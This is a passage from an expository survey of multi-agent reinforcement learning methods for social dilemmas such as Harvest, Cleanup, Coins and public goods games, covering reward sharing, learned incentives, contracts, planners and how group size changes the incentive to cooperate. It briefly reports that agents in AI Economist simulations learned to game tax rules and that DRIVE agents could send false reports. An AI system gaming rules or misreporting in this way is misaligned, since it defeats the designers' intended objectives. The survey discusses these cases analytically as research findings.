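|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| Uniform | 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| Uniform | 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed | 45° on average | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed | 60° on average | 861 (0.91) | 319 (0.64) |
| Mixed | 75° on average | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

The uniform altruists earned a lot but divided it very unequally. Every agent wanted the others to eat, but some still had to, and a few specialised in eating while the rest worked for them. McKee and colleagues regard this as a variant of the lazy-agent problem. The specialists played the same role whichever agents they met.

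The mixed populations with an average of 75° avoided this split, and in Cleanup they earned more than three times as much as the altruists. In one such population for each game, agents with higher targets cleaned more waste and more often spared the last apple in a patch. They also tended to go to the river before the orchard ran out of apples.

It is less clear that variety was the cause. No uniform population had a target of 75°, so the advantage may come from the average target instead. The only direct comparison is at 45°, where the mixed populations earned slightly more, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets was associated with a higher median return in HarvestPatch when the average target was high. There was no such effect in Cleanup.

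*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) examines another possible benefit of mixed populations. Agents can miss chances to cooperate with unfamiliar partners, and training them with partners that behave in varied ways is one promising way to prepare them.

More recently, Demir and colleagues pointed out that the angle becomes ambiguous when some rewards are negative, as they often are in games with fines. The formula gives −45° both for an agent that earns 1 while the others lose 1, which may be exploiting them, and for an agent that loses 1 while the others earn 1, which may be sacrificing itself for them. Demir's group prevented negative angles by rescaling each agent's reward to its own range, as they also did for inequity aversion. The correction also helped in Coins when one agent earned more per coin than the other.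 With it, both agents collected mostly their own coins, whereas ordinary social value orientation was only slightly better than selfish learning.

### Learning how much to share

In all the methods so far, the designer fixes how much each agent's reward depends on the others. Gemp and colleagues let agents adjust this during training. Their method, D3C, stands for "decentralized, differentiable, dynamic compromise". It works with losses, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and uses a matrix that records how each agent divides its own loss:

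| | To agent 1 | To agent 2 | To agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's loss | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Agent 2's loss | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Agent 3's loss | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Each row adds up to 1, and each agent controls its own row. Each column gives the weights used to calculate the loss that one agent learns from. If the original losses are 10, 20 and 30, agent 1 learns from 0.9 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 30 = 30. The other two learn from 13 and 17. The total is still 60 because the method only redistributes the losses. If every entry were 1/3, all three agents would learn from the group's average loss.

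An agent can use its row only to give the others a stake in its own result, which may lead them to behave better towards it. It can't use the row to give itself a stake in theirs. Willis and colleagues build their reward exchange on the same idea, but their agents fix the shares before play begins.

The aim of D3C is to reduce the price of anarchy, which is the group's total loss in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest total loss possible. A value of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium is as good as it gets. Nobody can calculate this ratio in most games, so Gemp and colleagues derived an upper limit on a local version of it, which covers only the strategies between an agent's current position and its next learning step. Each agent i tries to reduce its own part of the limit,

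ρᵢ = 1 + Δt × max(0, d(log fᵢ)/dt + ‖∇fᵢ‖² / (μfᵢ)).

Here fᵢ is the loss the agent learns from, Δt is the size of the learning step, and μ is a constant the designer chooses. The first term inside the brackets is positive when the agent's loss is rising. The second is large when the agent could still cut its loss a lot by changing its own strategy.

For reinforcement learning, D3C uses a simpler trial-and-error rule. Each agent starts by keeping 99 per cent of its own reward. It then makes a small random change to its shares and tests it for a random number of training steps. If its return falls during the trial, it moves its shares in the opposite direction. Otherwise it leaves them as they were before the trial.

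Gemp and colleagues first tested the method on a small road network. Four drivers can take either of two routes, and when they split evenly the trip takes 65 minutes. Adding a shortcut between the routes lengthens the trip to 80 minutes, because each driver saves time by using the shortcut whatever the others do, so all four use it. This effect is known as Braess's paradox. The price of anarchy is therefore 80/65, or about 1.23. Drivers using D3C brought the average ratio close to 1. The method also reached the best outcome in a ten-player Prisoner's Dilemma, where selfish learners had a ratio of 10/9.

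Results in the grid-world games were good but less stable. In Coins, D3C agents earned nearly as much as fully cooperative ones, though they sometimes went back to taking each other's coins before cooperating again. In five-agent Cleanup, they earned more than selfish agents, individually and as a group. They also took turns cleaning, so all five earned something, unlike the agents that Gemp and colleagues had trained on the group's return.

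It is uncertain whether a self-interested owner would accept D3C. Gemp and colleagues cite Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem that no mechanism can fully guarantee efficiency, a balanced budget, voluntary participation and stable behaviour all at once. D3C guarantees only the balanced budget. The reasons to join are that agents start out almost entirely selfish by design and that individual results were better in the experiments. Agents must also broadcast their rewards to everyone. The largest test had ten players, and Gemp and colleagues left very large populations to future work.

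### Sharing only with neighbours

An agent in a large system often affects only the agents near it. Yi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Share in Multi-Agent RL*, use this to limit who shares with whom. On each step, agent i divides its reward among itself and its neighbours, giving a share wᵢⱼ to agent j, and learns from

rᵢʷ = Σⱼ wⱼᵢ rⱼ,

where the sum runs over itself and its neighbours. As in D3C, the shares that an agent gives away add up to 1 with what it keeps, so the total stays the same. Each agent has two policies. One sets the shares and learns to raise the total reward of all agents. The other chooses actions and learns from the agent's reward after sharing.

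In a game called Jungle, 20 agents move around a grid with 12 sources of food. Eating earns 1. Attacking another agent earns 2 but costs the victim 4. Each agent shares with the three agents closest to it. The average rewards per step were:

| Method | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Selfish agents | 0.24 |
| Agents that also see their neighbours' observations | 0.66 |
| The same, with fixed reward shares | 0.71 |
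| The same, with learned reward shares | 0.86 |
| Estimated upper limit | 0.95 |

Learned sharing improved the result by 0.20, but agents had already gained 0.42 from seeing what their neighbours saw. QMIX, a method related to value decomposition that trains agents centrally to maximise the group's total reward, earned only 0.04. Its agents learned not to attack, but most of the time they didn't eat either. Yi and colleagues suggest that 20 agents may be too many for QMIX.

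Yi and colleagues also varied the number of agents from 10 to 50 and increased the food in proportion. The reward with learned sharing rose from 0.71 to 0.91, while the upper limit rose from 0.93 to 0.97. This is some of the best evidence that a method of sharing can work in larger groups. But the map stayed the same size, so food was closer in the larger groups. Each agent also had only three neighbours whatever the group's size, so the number of shares it had to learn did not grow.

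The third test used traffic lights at 36 intersections on a simulated grid, each with its own agent. Drivers waited at an average of 0.58 red lights per intersection with learned reward sharing, 0.78 when agents shared only observations, and 0.90 when they were selfish. QMIX did far worse, at 5.94, because it kept traffic moving in one direction and permanently stopped the other. On a network of 33 intersections in Shenzhen with real traffic flows, learned sharing had a similar advantage over sharing only observations, with averages of 1.71 and 2.02 respectively. Most agents gave away more of their reward at peak times.

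Traffic suits this method because a queue at one intersection soon affects the next. But in the public goods game, every contribution benefits every agent, so in a large group, sharing rewards with three neighbours would capture only a small part of a contribution's effect. The method also depends on a common designer, since the policy that sets an agent's shares is trained to raise everyone's total reward rather than the agent's own.

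## Agents and planners that learn which rewards to give

An agent that shares its reward lets others benefit when it does well, but it doesn't reward them for a particular action, such as cleaning the river. Several methods let agents reward each other for particular actions, and others leave the rewards to a planner outside the game. The methods differ in who provides the rewards, who has to agree to them, and what somebody must observe to set them.

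### Gifts as an ordinary action

The simplest approach is to add a gift to the actions an agent can already take. Lupu and Precup (2020), in *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with ten agents on a version of Harvest in which agents can remove one another from play but cannot impose fines. Each gift was worth 1, split equally among all the other agents within range. The researchers compared three rules:

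| Rule | Cost to the giver | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-sum | 1 per gift | None |
| Fixed budget | None | 40 gifts per episode |
| Replenishable budget | None | One gift for every two apples collected |

Agents that couldn't give gifts stripped the orchard between roughly episodes 1,500 and 3,500 of training. They then recovered by removing one another from play more often, which left fewer agents eating at any time. Groups with either kind of gift budget went through the same collapse. Groups with zero-sum gifts had only a brief dip and reached their best return around episode 2,500, nearly 2,000 episodes before the others.

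It isn't clear that these agents rewarded one another for restraint. They could not tell one another apart, and a gift went to everyone in range, so no agent could single out a neighbour that had left an apple unpicked. They also began firing at one another much earlier than the other groups did, and that alone could have protected the orchard.

Gifts have a clearer role in Stag Hunt, where they can reduce the risk of cooperating. In the earlier example, a selfish player hunts only if it expects its partner to hunt with probability at least 0.75. If its partner always gave it 2 when it hunted alone, a probability of 0.5 would be enough. *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) reports that agents in such games gave gifts early in training and then learned to hunt together, while agents without gifts often learned to forage. But gifts can also add new equilibria,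 in which an agent behaves well only if it receives a gift.

A gift that counts as an action uses up the agent's turn. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) avoids this by making the gift a separate yes-or-no decision, so an agent can move and give on the same step. In *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024), an agent passes on a fraction of its reward at each step, and the fraction depends on its relationship with the recipient. Both methods are zero-sum, since the giver loses what it gives, though the first also has a version with a budget.

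### Why agents learn not to give

Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, explain why ordinary reinforcement learning has trouble with gifts. In the two-agent version of Escape Room, one agent must pull a lever, losing 1, so that the other can leave and earn 10. If agent A gives agent B a reward of 2 for pulling the lever, B gains 1 and A still earns 8. Without the gift, B has no reason to pull the lever, and neither agent can earn anything.

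But A learns from its return within each episode. Early in training, B pulls the lever only by chance, and A's gift lowers its own return by 2 without changing what B has just done. B becomes more likely to pull the lever only after it has updated its policy, often over many episodes. Once B pulls it reliably, A earns 10 in an episode where it withholds the gift and 8 in one where it gives. Giving therefore lowers A's return in every episode, although A would never have earned the 10 without its earlier gifts.

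Agents with a gift action sometimes solved Escape Room, but their results varied greatly between runs. This is consistent with Lupu and Precup's result in Harvest, because their agents could benefit from gifts at certain stages of training without learning whom to reward and for what.

### Learning through the recipient's update

Yang and colleagues' method, LIO ("learning to incentivize others"), trains an agent to reward others by calculating how its rewards change what the recipients learn. Each agent has a policy for choosing its actions and a separate neural network, the incentive function, for choosing the rewards it gives. The incentive function takes the agent's observation and everyone else's actions, and produces a reward for each of the other agents. These rewards can't be negative, so an agent can't penalize others.

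Training repeats five steps:

1. The agents play an episode. Agent j's reward at each step is its extrinsic reward plus the payments it receives, rⱼ + Σᵢ gᵢⱼ, where gᵢⱼ is the payment from agent i.
2. Each agent updates its policy from those rewards. If θⱼ stands for the numbers that define agent j's policy, the update is θ̂ⱼ = θⱼ + κfⱼ, where κ is the size of the learning step and fⱼ is its direction, which depends on the payments.
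3. The agents play another episode with their updated policies.
4. Each giver works out how a small change to its incentive function would have changed the recipients' updates, and how those updates would have changed its own extrinsic return in the new episode.
5. Each giver adjusts its incentive function to raise that return, minus a cost for the payments it made in the first episode.

Step 4 is an application of the chain rule. If ηᵢ stands for the numbers that define agent i's incentive function and Jᵢ is its extrinsic return in the new episode, then

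∂Jᵢ/∂ηᵢ = Σⱼ (∂θ̂ⱼ/∂ηᵢ) × (∂Jᵢ/∂θ̂ⱼ).

The sum has one term for each recipient, so the calculation grows with the size of the group. In Escape Room, the first factor is positive because a larger reward makes B more likely to pull the lever, and the second is positive because A earns more when B pulls it. A therefore learns to give B a larger reward.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the calculation can be done exactly. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner −3. Suppose A pays B an amount g_C for cooperating and g_D for defecting. B's probability of cooperating then changes in proportion to

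g_C − g_D − 1,

because cooperating costs B 1 whatever A does. A gains 2 when B cooperates instead of defecting, again whatever A itself does. Each update therefore raises g_C and lowers g_D, until the expression is positive and B learns to cooperate. When both agents use LIO, both end up cooperating. This proof leaves out the cost of paying, and the matching experiment set that cost to zero. When the researchers paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner, the LIO agent defected and paid its partner to cooperate.

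### How well LIO worked

LIO came close to the best possible total in two versions of Escape Room. That total is 9 with two agents, and 8 with three agents when two must pull the lever. LIO agents also reached the best total in a five-agent version that required three at the lever. Selfish learners always had a negative total. The researchers ran each method 20 times in the two-agent and three-agent games.

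Any agent can win in these games, but the researchers also built a version where only A can leave and only B can pull the lever. An ordinary learner in B's place cooperated, but its average reward, including payments, was below the 0 it would have earned by staying put. A had to pay enough at first for B to learn to pull the lever, but as B explored less, it kept pulling even when the payment no longer covered its loss. Influencing a learner this way can therefore leave it worse off than if it had never been paid.

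The Cleanup experiments had only two agents, on small maps that both could see in full. The agents could neither turn nor fire at each other, and an episode lasted 50 steps. One LIO agent cleaned the river while the other ate nearly all the apples and gave rewards to the cleaner. Their combined reward came close to that of a single learner controlling both agents. Ordinary learners also learned to clean, but then competed for the apples.

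LIO also beat inequity aversion in Cleanup, over five runs on each map. But the comparison may have been unfavourable to inequity aversion. The researchers tuned how those agents explored and learned, but kept their guilt weight fixed at 0.05. If their smoothing followed the original formula, guilt reduced the reward for each apple by at most 0.84, so even an agent that was far ahead still gained by eating.

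It is also unclear how much the giver gave up. In Cleanup, the incentive function counted only one ten-thousandth of each reward given as a loss, so giving away 2 counted as a loss of 0.0002. A larger loss tends to drive all giving to zero before the agents have had time to learn from the rewards. In Escape Room, the incentive function counted the full loss but learned from it more slowly. Escape Room is therefore better evidence that an agent can learn to give rewards when giving them means a large loss.

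In LIO, a giver must know the recipient's policy and how the recipient learns. The researchers also tested a version in which each agent estimates the others' policies from their behaviour. This version solved Escape Room with two and three agents, but more slowly, and each agent still needed to know what the others observed and what rewards they received. LIO gives recipients no way to refuse a reward.

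### Influencing others without paying them

LIO is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent takes into account how it affects what others learn. An earlier method, LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, does this through the agent's actions alone. A LOLA agent adjusts its policy θᵢ to increase

Jᵢ(θᵢ, θⱼ + Δθⱼ),

where Δθⱼ is the other agent's next update, as predicted from the current policies. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, an agent that cooperates only after its partner has cooperated makes cooperation more rewarding for the partner to learn.

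A LOLA agent doesn't give up any reward directly, but its policy has to both earn reward and influence what the other agent learns. An action that would teach the other agent something useful may be a poor way to earn reward. LIO avoids this conflict by influencing others through the rewards it gives them, which leaves its policy free to pursue reward. It also measures the effect of the recipient's update after the update has happened, whereas LOLA relies on a prediction. When the recipient's update and the giver's used the same episode, LIO's results varied more between runs and the giver gave away more reward than it needed to.

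Yang's group also gave LOLA agents a gift action with a fixed value. In the version of Escape Room where only one agent can leave, these agents reached the cooperative outcome in 2 of 20 runs. This game doesn't test LOLA's main strength, influencing a partner through repeated play. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which does test it, LIO only matched LOLA's published results.

POLA-DiCE, a later method in this family, has done better than LOLA in two-agent Coins. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, compared the published results for both with their own tests of other methods. POLA-DiCE agents left each other's coins alone more often than agents with LOLA, LIO or inequity aversion. The researchers didn't rerun POLA-DiCE or LOLA because calculating the derivatives for large networks takes a lot of computation. More recent work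 applies opponent shaping to language models, as in the 2025 experiments described earlier.

### Exchanging tokens with neighbours

Other methods let agents influence one another's rewards without modelling how other agents learn. Phan and colleagues proposed one such method, MATE ("mutual acknowledgment token exchange"), in 2022. An agent that is doing at least as well as it expected sends each neighbour a token, x, which the neighbour adds to its reward. A neighbour that is satisfied with the result sends back x. Otherwise it sends back −x, which lowers the first agent's reward.

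In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators exchange tokens in both directions, so each gains 2x. A lone defector sends a token to its exploited partner and gets a negative token back. Altmann and colleagues propose DRIVE ("dynamic reward incentives for variable exchange"), which replaces the fixed token with a difference in reward. An agent that is doing at least as well as expected sends its neighbours its current reward. Each neighbour subtracts this from its own average reward so far and sends back the difference.

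Suppose a defector earns 0 and its exploited partner has averaged −3. The partner responds with −3 − 0 = −3. The defector adds this to its reward and ends up with −3, while the partner subtracts it and ends up with 0. The two have swapped payoffs:

| Own action / other's action | Original payoff | MATE, x = 1 | DRIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / cooperate | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Cooperate / defect | −3 | −2 | 0 |
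| Defect / cooperate | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Defect / defect | −2 | −2 | −2 |

With DRIVE, cooperating is better whatever the other agent does. With MATE, it is better against a cooperator and equally good against a defector, so a token of 1 is only just large enough. If every original payoff were ten times as large, the same token would be far too small, because an agent facing a cooperator would get −8 for cooperating and −1 for defecting. DRIVE would still work, because the differences would also be ten times as large. *MEDIATE* (2024) also tries to remove the need to choose the token in advance, which it describes as a central limitation of MATE.

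Altmann and colleagues tested both methods with two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, two and four in Coins, and twelve in Harvest, the largest group in any experiment on learned payments covered here. Agents in Harvest exchanged messages only with agents they could see. When rewards stayed the same throughout training, MATE and DRIVE were the most cooperative methods in four-agent Coins and in Harvest, with DRIVE slightly ahead in Coins and MATE slightly ahead in Harvest.

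The differences were larger when the researchers changed the scale of the rewards during training. In one test the rewards rose steadily to five times their original size, and in another they shrank to about 2 per cent of it. Neither change had much effect on DRIVE. Agents trained with MATE cooperated much less in almost every case, though in Harvest they withstood the steady rise. LIO withstood all the changes in four-agent Coins but not in the other games.

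In the same tests, inequity aversion never did better than ordinary selfish learning in Coins when rewards changed. The researchers used the weights from 2018, with an envy term far stronger than the one Demir and colleagues found best in two-agent Coins. Unsuitable weights may therefore have contributed to the poor result, along with the changing rewards.

In games where rewards come one apple at a time, DRIVE's formula also discourages agents from eating near others, even when the patch is full of apples. Suppose an agent in Harvest eats an apple while three neighbours, each averaging a reward of 0.1 per step, can exchange messages with it. The agent reports a reward of 1, and each neighbour sends back −0.9. If there are no other messages, the agent keeps only 0.1 of the apple's value, and each neighbour gains 0.9. The formula also creates new reward, since the neighbours gain 2.7 in total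 and the eater loses 0.9.

MATE creates new reward even with two agents, because both gain from a successful exchange and neither loses the tokens it sends. An owner that cares only about extrinsic reward could gain by ignoring this added reward, just as it could with an intrinsic reward.

Agents must also follow the rules honestly. A DRIVE agent that reports a false difference can penalise a neighbour that has done nothing wrong. Altmann and colleagues argue that an agent gains no stable advantage by staying silent, because it loses the benefits of the exchange. They accept, though, that a silent defector may escape the penalty for a time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a defector that never reports its reward keeps its 0 and avoids the −3. If the defector's owner can switch off its messages, someone else has to make the agent take part.

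### Contracts and what enforces them

In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) proposed formal contracts for reinforcement learners, in which agents agree before play on binding transfers of reward. Suppose that in the five-player public goods game with a per-capita return of 0.4, a contract requires any agent that keeps its unit to transfer 0.7 to the other four, split equally. Keeping a unit normally earns 0.6 more than giving it, but under the contract it earns 0.1 less, whatever the others do. If all five agents sign, all five give, each earns 2 instead of 1, and no transfers are made.

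Every agent would gain from this contract compared with having none, but each would gain even more by staying out while the others signed. If four agents sign, they still give and earn 1.6 each, while the outsider keeps its unit and earns 2.6. Because the four are still better off than they would be without a contract, a threat to call it off unless everyone joins isn't necessarily credible. The agents need a rule that the contract takes effect only if all of them accept, and they must not be able to draw up a smaller one afterwards.

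Enforcement is also a problem, because an agent that has kept its unit would rather not hand over the 0.7. Somebody has to see who kept a unit and be able to collect the 0.7 from them. In a simulation, the program can transfer the reward, but independent owners would need a court, a deposit made in advance, or a platform that controls their accounts. A contract in Cleanup would also have to define which actions count as doing one's share of the cleaning.

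Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, avoid some of these difficulties by adding a principal, which receives everything the agents produce and pays them a share. At each step, the principal offers every agent the same share. Agents that accept receive that share of what they produce, minus a fixed cost for acting. Agents that refuse earn nothing. The principal sees what each agent produces but not how skilled it is.

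The principal and the agents learn together, but the principal learns more slowly because it might otherwise cut the agents' share to zero before they had learned to refuse. The system still collapsed when the principal maximised only its own profit. In a version of Coins with two agents, all parties together earned 3.4, compared with 44.6 when there was no principal and the agents kept everything.

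The researchers then penalised the principal for inequality. Its new objective was

profit − λ × variance,

where the variance measures how unequal the parties' total earnings are, including the principal's, and λ sets how much this matters. The results in Coins, averaged over five runs, were:

| Principal | Total earned | Equality | Poorest party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 3.4 | 0.20 | −0.2 |
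| Always pays two-thirds | 45.5 | 0.95 | 11.2 |
| Penalised for inequality, λ = 1 | 45.5 | 0.99 | 14.7 |

Learning the share made the outcome more equal than a fixed two-thirds did, but it didn't increase the total. Part of the gain also went to the principal. With earnings almost equal among the three parties, the two agents together received about 30, compared with 44.6 without a principal. The agents had reason to accept the principal's offers only because they would earn nothing if they refused.

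In a more complex game, where two agents gather resources, trade and build houses, a principal with λ = 0.1 raised the total from 171 to 306, but with λ = 1 the total was only 152. Results varied widely between runs. Both games had two agents and a principal, so the results don't show whether one share would suit a large group with many skill levels.

### Planners outside the game

When one designer controls all the agents, a planner can set their training rewards without negotiating with them. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, evolution selected the agents' intrinsic rewards, as a planner would. The agents did not give up any reward to fund these intrinsic rewards and could not refuse them. But the method needed information about every agent's rewards, and it could evaluate an intrinsic reward only after agents had trained with it.

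A planner can also learn a reward from examples of good and bad group behaviour. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, wanted agents to keep an orchard alive after a sudden loss of apples. They recorded 500 episodes of two agents moving at random on a small map, and removed some apples halfway through each one. They scored each episode on how much the agents ate, how many apples remained, how equally the agents shared the apples, and how long the agents went without food. For each score, they compared the episode with a baseline in which no apples disappeared.

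The overall score was the harmonic mean of the four measures, which gives extra weight to the worst one. If three measures score 1 and the fourth scores 0.2, the harmonic mean is 0.5, whereas the ordinary average is 0.8. The researchers ranked the episodes by this score and fitted a reward function that gave a higher total to the better episode in each pair. Agents learned from the fitted reward, which depended only on the current state, and never received the score.

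Some of the fitted rewards led agents to preserve the orchard by hardly eating, which earned a high score for resilience but little food. The researchers therefore chose a hybrid that added each agent's own reward for eating. Agents trained on it ate the last apple in 13.2 per cent of test episodes, far less often than agents trained in other ways, and ate more in total.

The researchers repeated the procedure with four agents on a larger map, running 50 test episodes of up to 2,000 steps:

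| Training reward | Last apple eaten | Average episode length | Average apples eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 6 episodes | 1,923 | 22.9 |
| Own apples only | 25 episodes | 1,450 | 16.7 |
| None (random moves) | 50 episodes | 760 | 14.5 |

The hybrid clearly helped the orchard survive, though its gain in the resilience score was not statistically significant. It also relied on expert knowledge, since the best reward function used six features the researchers had designed by hand, such as the number of apples left and each agent's distance from the nearest one. The planner had to see the whole map and know exactly when the disruption began.

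Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, let a neural network find the relevant features. Their method, MARP ("multi-agent reward prediction"), trains one reward model for all the agents. The model looks at what an agent sees and does, and predicts a reward for it. An outside judge compares pairs of whole episodes by a measure such as the group's total return or its equality. If the predicted rewards in two episodes add up to x and y, the model's probability that the first is better is

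eˣ / (eˣ + eʸ).

For totals of 3 and 1, this probability is 0.88. Training adjusts the model until its probabilities match the judge's choices. The agents then learn from the model's predictions, and the model keeps learning from the new episodes the agents produce.

Suppose the agents in one episode eat the last apples in several patches, while those in another leave those apples so the patches can regrow, and earn more overall. To predict a higher total for the second episode, the model has to predict less reward for eating an isolated apple. The researchers tried adding up the predictions for all the agents in an episode, and also comparing individual agents' records. In the individual comparisons, they gave every agent its group's ranking, even if it had behaved differently from the rest.

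Both versions let five agents escape overharvesting in Harvest, while the same algorithm trained on the agents' own rewards never did. The version that added up the whole group learned to reward eating less when no other apples were nearby. The version that compared individuals showed no such difference, although its agents also learned to cooperate, so it is less clear how that version solved credit assignment.

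The planner could also change its goal by changing the measure. When the judge's measure was total return alone, equality fell in the version that compared individuals. When the measure was total return multiplied by equality, both versions kept equality high without reducing total return. Each new goal required training a new reward model.

Caftory and colleagues didn't compare MARP with a team reward, a natural test when the goal was total return. A team reward greatly raised returns in Guo and colleagues' experiments on open Harvest, so a designer can reduce overharvesting without learning a reward model. MARP may be more useful for a goal such as equality, which a designer can measure at the end of an episode but cannot easily divide into rewards for individual actions.

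Despite its title, the paper doesn't test regulation of agents that belong to different owners. MARP replaces each agent's reward for eating with the model's prediction, which a regulator outside the companies that train the agents could not normally do. Such a regulator would have to use taxes or subsidies, as in the AI Economist simulations that Caftory's group discusses. In those, a planner learns tax schedules while the agents learn to earn a living. The agents pay the taxes without having to consent to them, and some learned to game the rules.

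## How group size changes the incentive to cooperate

Most experiments so far have used a dozen agents or fewer, so they give little idea of how much harder cooperation becomes in a group of five hundred. In the public goods game, though, simple algebra shows how much an agent must care about others to cooperate at any group size.

The effect of group size on the incentive to cooperate depends on whether the multiplier k grows with the group. If k stays at 2, each contribution still produces 2 units, so each agent's share shrinks as the group grows. If k grows in proportion to the group, the per-capita return a stays at 0.4. A weather forecast is an example of the second case, because it is just as useful to one reader when others read it too.

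### How much of its own reward an agent can keep

Under reward exchange, the agreement that Willis and colleagues propose, each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. When an agent gives its unit, its own reward changes by a − 1 and every other agent's reward rises by a. It keeps s of its own change and receives a share (1 − s)/(N − 1) of each of the N − 1 increases, so in total it gains

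s(a − 1) + (1 − s)a = a − s.

Giving is therefore the better choice when s is below a, whatever the others do. Willis and colleagues define the self-interest level as the largest share that agents can keep while cooperation remains the better choice, and in this game it equals a. Prosocial weighting gives the same threshold with s = 1 − p. A guilty agent gives only if its β is at least 1 − a and enough others give.

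With k fixed at 2, the thresholds are:

| Agents | Per-capita return a | Lowest β | s must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| 500 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

With a fixed at 0.4, they don't change:

| Agents | Multiplier k | Lowest β | s must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 500 | 200 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Group size alone therefore doesn't make cooperation harder. What matters is how the benefit of each contribution spreads through the group.

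When k is fixed, reward exchange comes close to a team reward. Under a team reward, the share of its own reward that an agent keeps is s = 1/N. With k = 2, an agent can keep less than twice that share and still have an incentive to give. In a group of 50, other agents' rewards then make up more than 96 per cent of the reward an agent learns from, which brings back the credit assignment problem of team rewards. A difference reward avoids this problem because it gives each agent an incentive of k − 1 to give, whatever the group size.

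The required guilt weight, β, also rises with group size but never exceeds 1, so a designer could meet the threshold in a group of any size by setting β to 1 for every agent. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out such a value for people, but software agents can have it. However, agents with a strong guilt weight may stop eating apples, as Mohamed and colleagues found in Cleanup.

Experiments with people offer a small test of the case where k is fixed. The results that Fehr and Schmidt collected include groups of 8 with a return of 0.2 and groups of 16 with a return of 0.1, so k was 1.6 in both. In the final round, 75 per cent of players gave nothing in the groups of 8 and 84 per cent in the groups of 16. The difference is in the expected direction, but only 32 people played in the larger groups, so it could easily be chance. The return had a clearer effect. In an experiment by Isaac and Walker, 83 per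 cent gave nothing when the return was 0.3 and 57 per cent when it was 0.75.

### Concern for the group and concern for each member

A threshold of s = 0.04 suggests that agents in a group of 50 must be almost selfless. Measured differently, the requirement is less extreme. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add a fraction w of the group's total to each player's payoff and look for the smallest w that makes the best outcome a Nash equilibrium. In the public goods game, giving costs an agent 1 − a and raises the group's total by k − 1, so

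w = (1 − a)/(k − 1).

An agent with this payoff counts its own reward with a weight of 1 + w and every other agent's with a weight of w. The table gives w, followed in brackets by the weight of one other agent's reward relative to its own:

| Agents | k fixed at 2 | a fixed at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 (0.38) | 0.60 (0.38) |
| 50 | 0.96 (0.49) | 0.032 (0.031) |
| 500 | 0.996 (0.50) | 0.003 (0.003) |

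With k fixed, an agent never has to value another agent's reward more than half as much as its own to cooperate. Its own reward is a tiny part of the total only because there are so many other agents. If a is fixed instead, the weight it must give to each other agent's reward falls almost to zero, because one contribution helps hundreds of agents.

Apt and Schäfer also give a formula for a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players, in which cooperating costs a player c and gives b to each of the others. In this game, w is c/(b(N − 1) − c), which falls as the group grows, whereas w rises in their public goods game. Substituting b = a and c = 1 − a turns the first formula into the one for the public goods game, so both describe the same game. The trends differ because, as the group grows, b stays constant in the Prisoner's Dilemma but shrinks in the public goods game.

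### How many free riders a group can tolerate

The threshold for guilt assumed that everyone else gives. Suppose instead that f agents keep their unit. Each giver is then 1 behind every free rider, which costs it αf/(N − 1). If a giver switches to keeping, it gains 1 − a and escapes this penalty, but it is now 1 ahead of all the remaining givers and pays β(N − 1 − f)/(N − 1). Giving is stable only if

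f/(N − 1) ≤ (a + β − 1)/(α + β).

This matches the condition Fehr and Schmidt prove, apart from the borderline case. They also show that the right-hand side is below a/2 for all the weights they allow. If free riders make up more than a/2 of the other players, nobody gives.

Under this limit, if k is fixed, a group of any size can tolerate fewer than k/2 free riders, which means none when k is 2. If a is instead fixed at 0.4, the number a group can tolerate grows with its size. With α = 1 and β = 0.8, free riders can make up a ninth of the other members, which allows none in a group of 5, but 5 in a group of 50 and 55 in a group of 500.

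The difference matters if a designer can't be sure that every agent has the guilt term. Suppose each agent has a 5 per cent chance of being selfish, and all the others have enough guilt to give when nobody free rides. The chance that a group has few enough free riders is then:

| Agents | k fixed at 2 | a fixed at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 77% |
| 50 | 8% | 96% |
| 500 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% |

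If *a* is held fixed, the larger group is safer, because its proportion of selfish agents is less likely to be far above 5 per cent. Guilt still doesn't guarantee cooperation, since it is also an equilibrium for nobody to give.

### The argument for very large groups

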